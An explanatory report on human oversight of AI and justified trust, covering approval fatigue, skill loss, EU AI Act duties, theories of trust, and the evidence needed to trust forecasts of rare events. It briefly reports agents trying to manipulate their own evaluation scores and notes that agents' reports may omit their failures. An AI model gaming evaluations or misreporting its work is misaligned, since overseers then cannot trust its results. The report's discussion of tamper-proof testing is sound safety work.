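Analysts who start out careful may become less so. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a user describes checking a system's work at first, then becoming "mindless" once it had proved reliable. Another reports that their coding skills are "getting rusty." In a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, discussed in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, recruiters made less effort as the quality of their AI improved. People also tend to make less effort when they share responsibility with others.

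Each reviewer has reason to check less carefully, since most checks find nothing. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The reviewer will see a harmful request only once every five days on average. Mitchell and colleagues call the result "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Analysts cannot realistically read everything their agents produce either. Inc. Russia reports that in Anthropic's study of its own staff, AI agents were working six times as many hours as people by August 2026. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read all of their agents' output. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends saving human attention for steps that are hard to reverse, highly uncertain or likely to affect other people, such as disconnecting a hospital's computers.

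Loss of skill is slower and harder to measure. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they have to take over. The ministry has particular reason to worry, because a failure that shuts down 20 hospitals' records could also cut off its AI. Ahmed and colleagues note that most research on human-AI collaboration consists of short laboratory studies, while skills may take months or years to fade. Much of the evidence from users is also self-reported.

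One remedy is to keep people practicing. The Decoder describes a Google DeepMind paper that suggests AI should occasionally give people tasks it could do itself. The ministry could have analysts handle one in 20 cases, chosen at random, without AI and track their accuracy. If their accuracy falls over a year while the cases stay about as difficult, the analysts are probably losing skill. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognize fatigue.

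### The legal duty to oversee AI

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that may not include a tool that only ranks hospitals for inspection. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, guard against automation bias, and intervene, override the system or disregard its output. Organizations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

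The duty was due to start on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agency should check which date now applies to its system.

Critics object that reviewers often cannot catch the errors they are responsible for. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the rules describe what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether they realistically can. A reviewer may have a minute to judge work that took an agent hundreds of steps, and the agent's reports may leave out its failures. Passi and Singh (2026) likewise argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents require more than a human in the loop. The DeepMind paper warns of a "moral crumple zone," in which people with no real control over a system take the blame when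 it fails.

This objection is strongest when human review is the only safeguard. Reviewers can still be useful if they have enough time, evidence of their own and the power to stop the system, and an agency can test how well they catch errors. If the ministry plants 50 realistic errors over several months and its reviewers catch 15, they probably miss most of the real errors too. The ministry would then have to give them fewer cases and better evidence, add automatic checks, or take the decision away from the AI. Asking reviewers to sign a form saying they have checked each case would not help them catch more errors.

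## Deciding whether trust in the system is justified

An analyst can follow an accurate system for a bad reason. This would appear in the ministry's log as correct reliance, but the analyst would keep following the system even if it got worse. To judge whether trust is justified, the ministry has to know why analysts trust the system as well as how often following it leads to the right result.

### Trust in a stated contract

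Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people trust an AI system to keep a particular contract, meaning a stated or implied commitment about what it will do. The ministry's contract for its forecasting system might read:

> For each of the ministry's 400 hospitals, the system will give the probability that the records system will be down for more than four hours in the next 30 days. Over a year, its average Brier score will be below 0.08.

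An official could reasonably trust the system to keep this contract but not to predict how long an outage will last. Trust also requires risk, so accepting an answer does not count as trust if nothing depends on the answer.

In this account, a system is trustworthy if it can keep the contract, and a person's trust in it is warranted if that ability causes the trust. The test is whether the person would trust the system less if someone made it worse at its task.

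Suppose the forecasting system is accurate and two officials trust it. One trusts it because of its Brier score over the past year. The other has never looked at the score but likes the professional charts. The second official's trust is well placed only by luck. Companies with large budgets can afford both good models and good designers, so the two often go together, but good charts do not make forecasts accurate. If the supplier switched to a weaker model and kept the charts, the first official would see the score get worse within months, but the second would not notice the change.

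A system can deserve some trust even if its overall accuracy is poor. Suppose it sorts incident reports into several categories and is right on 90% of reports from clinics but only 10% of those from hospitals. If half of the reports come from each, it is right only half the time overall, but an analyst who knows about this difference can still trust it on clinic reports.

Warranted trust can come from a system's reasoning or from its results, just as a patient may trust a doctor who cites respected studies or one with a long record of correct diagnoses. It can also come from an expert's test of the system, provided the expert would have reported a bad result.

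Jacovi and colleagues' causal test does not determine how much trust is appropriate. An official whose trust changes with the Brier score may still expect too much of the system at every score.

### Rival accounts

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See focus on the amount of trust. They consider trust appropriate when it matches what the system can do, and they call this match calibration. Overtrust can lead to over-reliance, and distrust to under-reliance. Calibration in this sense compares a person's trust with a machine's ability rather than probabilities with outcomes.

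Analysts should also adjust their trust to the particular system, function and moment. An analyst who expects every system to be right about 70% of the time will trust one that is right 50% of the time too much and one that is right 95% of the time too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had a level of trust in their navigation system that suited its usual performance but was far too high when it malfunctioned. They did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground.

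An agency can more easily measure whether an official's trust matches a system's performance than whether the performance caused that trust. But both officials in the example would pass the first test, including the one whose trust matched by luck. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, also counts trust as warranted whenever someone trusts a system that deserves it. The cause matters mainly because suppliers often replace their models, and only trust that depends on performance will adjust afterward.

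It is harder to judge what a system can do when nobody can see how it works, but the philosopher Juan Durán thinks it is still possible. Durán and Formanek (2019) argued in *Grounds for trust* that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán (2025) extends this idea to machine learning in *Beyond transparency* and describes three kinds of evidence for reliability: the system's technical performance, how well its design fits scientific knowledge of the subject, and whether other experts have tested and debated it.

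Durán uses an example from 2016 to show why performance alone does not justify trust. Two computer scientists trained a program on more than 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Durán still thinks the program's output does not justify believing that someone is a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions that a photo does not show.

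A system can also be reliable in one place but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for diagnosing cancer and recommending treatments, had some success in the United States. But in South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its results matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnoses.

Durán does not say how to weigh different kinds of evidence when they conflict. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that reliability is a good standard for output that people can check, such as the identification of an enemy vehicle, but a poor one for plans and predictions, because the best available plan may fail and a bad one may succeed. Pfaff would instead judge whether the people and machines together fit their environment well enough to understand it and adapt. This is sensible for a one-off plan, but agencies can score predicted probabilities over many questions,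 and Pfaff offers no comparable way to measure fit.

Other philosophers reject the idea of trusting a machine. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) contrasts a burglar who merely relies on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday with a patient who trusts the doctor they have seen for 15 years. According to the theories Hatherley reviews, trust involves the other person's goodwill or obligations. An AI has neither, and blaming it for a fatal mistake would make no sense, so people can rely on it but not trust it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the EU's expert group on AI, has called the term "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, according to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025). *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) argues that people trust the institutions, professionals and accountability mechanisms around an AI system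 rather than the system alone.

Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, still apply the word "trust" to AI but drop the requirement of goodwill. They hold that positive expectations about how an AI will behave may be enough, and add that people usually have to trust the system's provider as well.

Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "trust". If the ministry spoke only of reliance, it would still need the same evidence to decide when to rely on the system. But Hatherley's point about blame matters in practice, because somebody has to answer for the system's mistakes.

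### Seven conditions and their tests

Taken together, these accounts suggest seven conditions that an agency can test.

The system needs a stated task. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, point out that financial authorities often have abstract goals such as "ensure financial stability," which are hard to turn into objectives for an AI. To test its own statement of the task, the ministry could give it to two people and ask them to judge whether the event happened in each of 20 borderline outcomes. If they often disagree, the statement is too vague.

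Deciding whether trust in the system is justified requires a record of its performance on similar cases. Jacovi and colleagues list three assumptions behind any such record: the test data are accurate and representative, conditions have hardly changed since the test, and the score measures what the contract specifies. Google Flu Trends had an excellent record until conditions changed. The ministry should score the system separately on recent months and on each type of hospital, because a good average can hide poor performance on a particular group.

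The ministry also has to know how large the system's errors are and whether its probabilities are calibrated. If a well-calibrated system gives 600 independent forecasts of 20%, the number of events that happen could easily be anywhere from 101 to 139. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests asking how much the answer varies when someone repeats the same question and when someone alters it slightly. A forecast that jumps from 5% to 30% because someone reworded the question is not a sound basis for an inspection.

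Analysts need a warning when a case is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the cases used to train or test the system. Without one, a failure can look like an ordinary answer, as when weather models trained without severe cyclones forecast moderate ones instead. The ministry could write 50 reports about invented software and new kinds of fault, mix them with 500 ordinary reports, and count how many of each trigger a warning. A good result would be only modest evidence, because the next real surprise may be something nobody at the ministry could have invented. Larwood and colleagues say that systems may have difficulty detecting the edge of the range they were designed for, and suggest leaving a safety margin inside it.

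The system must not be able to influence its own evaluation. In August 2026 the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI agents had tried to manipulate how a program scored them (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Scoring rules can also change a result greatly. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) puts the length of task one model could complete at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The ministry should fix the rules in advance, withhold the test questions from the supplier, and take outcomes from a register that the system cannot edit. It could then pay a tester to try to get a good score without doing the task.

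Users' trust has to follow the evidence. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that an AI can earn trust on tasks with plenty of data and fixed rules, and that the savings then tempt people to use it for critical tasks that suit it less. The ministry could turn Jacovi and colleagues' thought experiment into a real one. On practice cases with feedback, it would vary the quality of the model and the look of the display separately, after telling analysts that quality may vary. With invented numbers, analysts might follow the advice this often:

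| | Plain display | Polished display |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 70% | 73% |
| Weak model | 42% | 45% |

These analysts respond mainly to the model's ability. If they followed both models 45% of the time with the plain display and 70% with the polished one, they would be responding to the display instead. The ministry would still need its reliance rates to tell whether the analysts follow the advice too often or too rarely.

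Finally, a named person must be answerable for the system and able to stop its use. The ministry can test this with an unannounced drill in which that person switches the system off and the staff work a shift without it. If nobody is sure who has the authority, or the work stops, the ministry has not met this condition. Hospitals also need a way to challenge decisions based on the system's output.

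Danielsson and Uthemann also ask whether a mistake would be catastrophic. The worse the possible mistake, the stronger the evidence should be for every condition.

### How much evidence rare events require

For the events that matter most, the record on similar cases is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the system has warned of every serious outage so far, n in all. If it really misses a share p of them, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

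upper limit ≈ 3 / n

A system that caught 20 out of 20 outages could still be missing about 14% of them. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, the ministry would need about 300 outages without a single miss, or 473 with one miss. At the rates used in earlier examples, collecting 300 events would take very different lengths of time:

| Event | How often it happens | Time to collect 300 |
|---|---|---|
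| One hospital's records are down for more than four hours | 40 a month | About 8 months |
| One hospital's records are down for a week | 1 a month | 25 years |
| At least 20 hospitals lose their records for more than a day | 2 in 25 years | 3,750 years |

The ministry would have to count false alarms too, because a system that always gives a warning never misses anything.

Checking probabilities is just as slow. Suppose an event has a 1% chance on each question. One forecaster always says 1% and another always says 3%. In the long run, the second forecaster's Brier score will be worse by the square of the gap between the forecasts, 0.02² = 0.0004. On a single question, the difference between their scores typically varies by about ten times that much. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the ministry would need roughly

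number of questions = 31.4 × p(1 − p) / gap²

where p is the true chance. This gives 31.4 × 0.0099 / 0.0004, or about 780 questions. Only about eight of the events would happen, so the formula, which relies on a normal approximation, is rough. Telling 0.1% from 0.3% would take about 7,800.

The questions must also be independent, but hospitals that share software tend to fail together. If the correlation between outcomes is 0.01, 780 questions are equivalent to only about 89 independent ones. The formula is the same one that converts models with shared errors into an equivalent number of independent sources.

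### Are crises too different to learn from?

Collecting more cases helps only if they resemble future ones. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) doubt that past financial crises resemble future ones closely enough. They also cite a database in which the typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43. They argue that almost every crisis since 1763 has had the same three underlying causes: banks borrow too much, rush for safe assets when trouble starts, and stop trusting one another because nobody can see who is in danger. But the details that regulators need differ each time. Authorities try to prevent the crises they can foresee, so the ones that happen tend to start in places nobody was monitoring. In 2008 a key channel was risky mortgages packaged into complex investments, and regulators realized only afterward which data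 would have revealed the danger.

Data from ordinary days cannot make up for the lack of crisis data, because banks behave differently in a crisis. In Danielsson and Uthemann's illustration, banks pursue profit on 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the remaining one. Banks also adapt to new rules, and even they may not know how they will react under stress. An AI's advice is therefore most likely to be wrong in a crisis, when it matters most.

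One reply is that crises have warning signs even if each takes its own course. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) found in *Predictable Financial Crises* that after credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly for three years, the chance of a crisis within the next three years was 40%, compared with about 7% in normal times. They could estimate this because they combined data from many countries, 42 of them from 1950 to 2016 according to Advisor Perspectives' *Financial crises are predictable* (2022). At one crisis every 43 years, a complete record of that size would contain about 65 crises, although many countries had theirs together in 2008. Checking a gap as large as the one between 40% and 7% also requires only about 70 independent cases, rather than 780.

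Machine learning has a mixed record of predicting crises. A presentation by Gelos cites one study in which machine learning predicted banking crises poorly and two in which it did better on crises defined more broadly. A broader definition gives a model more cases to learn from, but some of those cases may be less relevant to the worst crises.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Danielsson and Uthemann agree that crises share causes, and the warning signs found by Greenwood and colleagues do not show which bank will fail first or how panic will spread. A 40% chance of a crisis may be enough to justify making banks hold more capital, though banks might then find ways around the rule and make the warning sign less reliable. The evidence therefore supports using models to estimate the risk of a crisis more than using them to manage one. This is not a reason to prefer people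 to models, because people have just as few past crises to learn from.

### Substitutes for a track record

When the record is too short, the ministry can look for indirect evidence, such as near misses. These are events that could have become disasters but didn't, like a faulty update that reaches three hospitals before someone stops it. Danielsson and Uthemann use past market stress caused by trading programs, including the crash of October 19, 1987, and more recent "flash crashes," to suggest how an AI-driven crisis might unfold. At 30 near misses a year, the ministry would have 300 cases within ten years, but a safeguard worked in all of them. An 8% yearly chance of a nationwide outage could mean 30 incidents a year, of which one in 375 gets out of control. The ministry could soon check a forecast of how many incidents happen each year, but it would need centuries of records to check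 how often one gets out of control.

A short-range proxy is a related quantity whose outcome is known soon. *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning*, by Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues, forecasts stress in three US markets. Its models' errors, measured across the whole range of possible outcomes, were up to 27% lower than those of simpler statistical models, with the largest gains in forecasts 3 to 12 months ahead. Forecasters can test such predictions many times, which gives them better evidence than having no record. But a model that predicts ordinary stress well may fail when banks switch from seeking profit to trying to survive.

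Researchers can also test a model on past disasters that were withheld from its training, which provides real outcomes without the wait. But developers who know what happened in 2008 may still use hindsight to choose the right data for the model. The fairest test withholds an entire kind of event, as the cyclone experiment did, and gives the model only data that people were already collecting and considered relevant at the time.

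In a stress test, people invent a severe scenario and see how the system responds. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that central banks send scenarios to private firms' AI systems, add up the responses, send the result back and repeat. Stopping after one round can understate the damage. Suppose prices fall by 5%, and every 1% fall leads the systems to sell enough to cut prices by another 0.6%. A test with one round will show a total fall of 8%, but the full fall is 12.5%. Stress tests can find dangerous reactions but not how likely they are, and they cover only the scenarios people think of. Firms may also adjust their systems to look good in the test.

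Checking the system's reasoning can reveal whether it reached a plausible answer for a bad reason. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets* (2025) describes a tool that forecasts market stress and explains each forecast. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust based on reasoning has two requirements. The user must understand how the model really reached its answer, and that process must match what the user has reason to consider sound. A convincing explanation may meet neither requirement. The ministry can test an explanation by changing the facts in the file. If the explanation for a low outage forecast is that the supplier tests its updates, removing that fact should raise the forecast probability of an outage. If it doesn't, the explanation is probably wrong.

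All of these tests are better at exposing a bad system than at proving that one is good. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 50% chance that a system can forecast nationwide outages well. A good system would pass a proxy test 90% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time. Passing raises the ministry's confidence only to 60%, while failing lowers it to 20%. Near misses and hidden past cases deserve the most weight because they involve real outcomes, but the ministry still has to judge how closely they resemble the disaster it fears.

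### One system that passes and one that does not

Google DeepMind's hurricane model comes close to meeting all seven conditions when the task is to forecast a storm's track. A hypothetical AI system that advises a central bank during a financial crisis does not:

| Condition | Hurricane tracks | Advice in a financial crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Stated task | Give the storm's position up to five days ahead | "Preserve financial stability" |
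| Record on similar cases | Two seasons of forecasts | Few crises, with different details |
| Known error | Average error for each forecast range | Unknown in a crisis |
| Warning of unusual cases | Partial: forecasters compare it with other models | Weak: nobody knows in advance which data will matter |
| Evaluation it cannot influence | The hurricane center compares forecasts with the storm's actual path | The advice changes the outcome |
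| Trust that follows evidence | Likely: forecasters see the errors, but no reliance rates are available | Doubtful: trust may come from success on routine tasks |
| Someone answerable who can stop it | Forecasters issue the official track and can ignore the model | Possible on paper, but there may be no time |

The two conditions that the hurricane model does not fully meet matter less for track forecasts than they would for wind speed forecasts, because a lack of severe storms in the training data hardly affected track forecasts in the cyclone experiment. The same evidence would not justify trusting a learned model's peak wind forecast for a record-breaking storm, because forecasting peak winds is a different contract.

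The AI crisis adviser might still give good advice, but nobody could know beforehand. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to compress crises that once took days or weeks into minutes or hours, which would leave officials little time to question its recommendations. They still want authorities to build their own AI systems and use them to simulate possible responses. Simulating responses is a more modest contract than giving advice during a crisis, and officials could test much of it in advance.

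The ministry could be justified in trusting its forecasting system for one task but not for another. Within about eight months, it could have observed enough ordinary outages to judge the system's forecasts for single hospitals. It would have almost no direct evidence about forecasts of a nationwide failure, even if they came from the same model. It could still use the nationwide forecasts to choose which hospitals to examine first, because a mistake would waste only a few days. But a forecast that puts the chance of a nationwide failure at 1% rather than 3% would not justify canceling a backup system.
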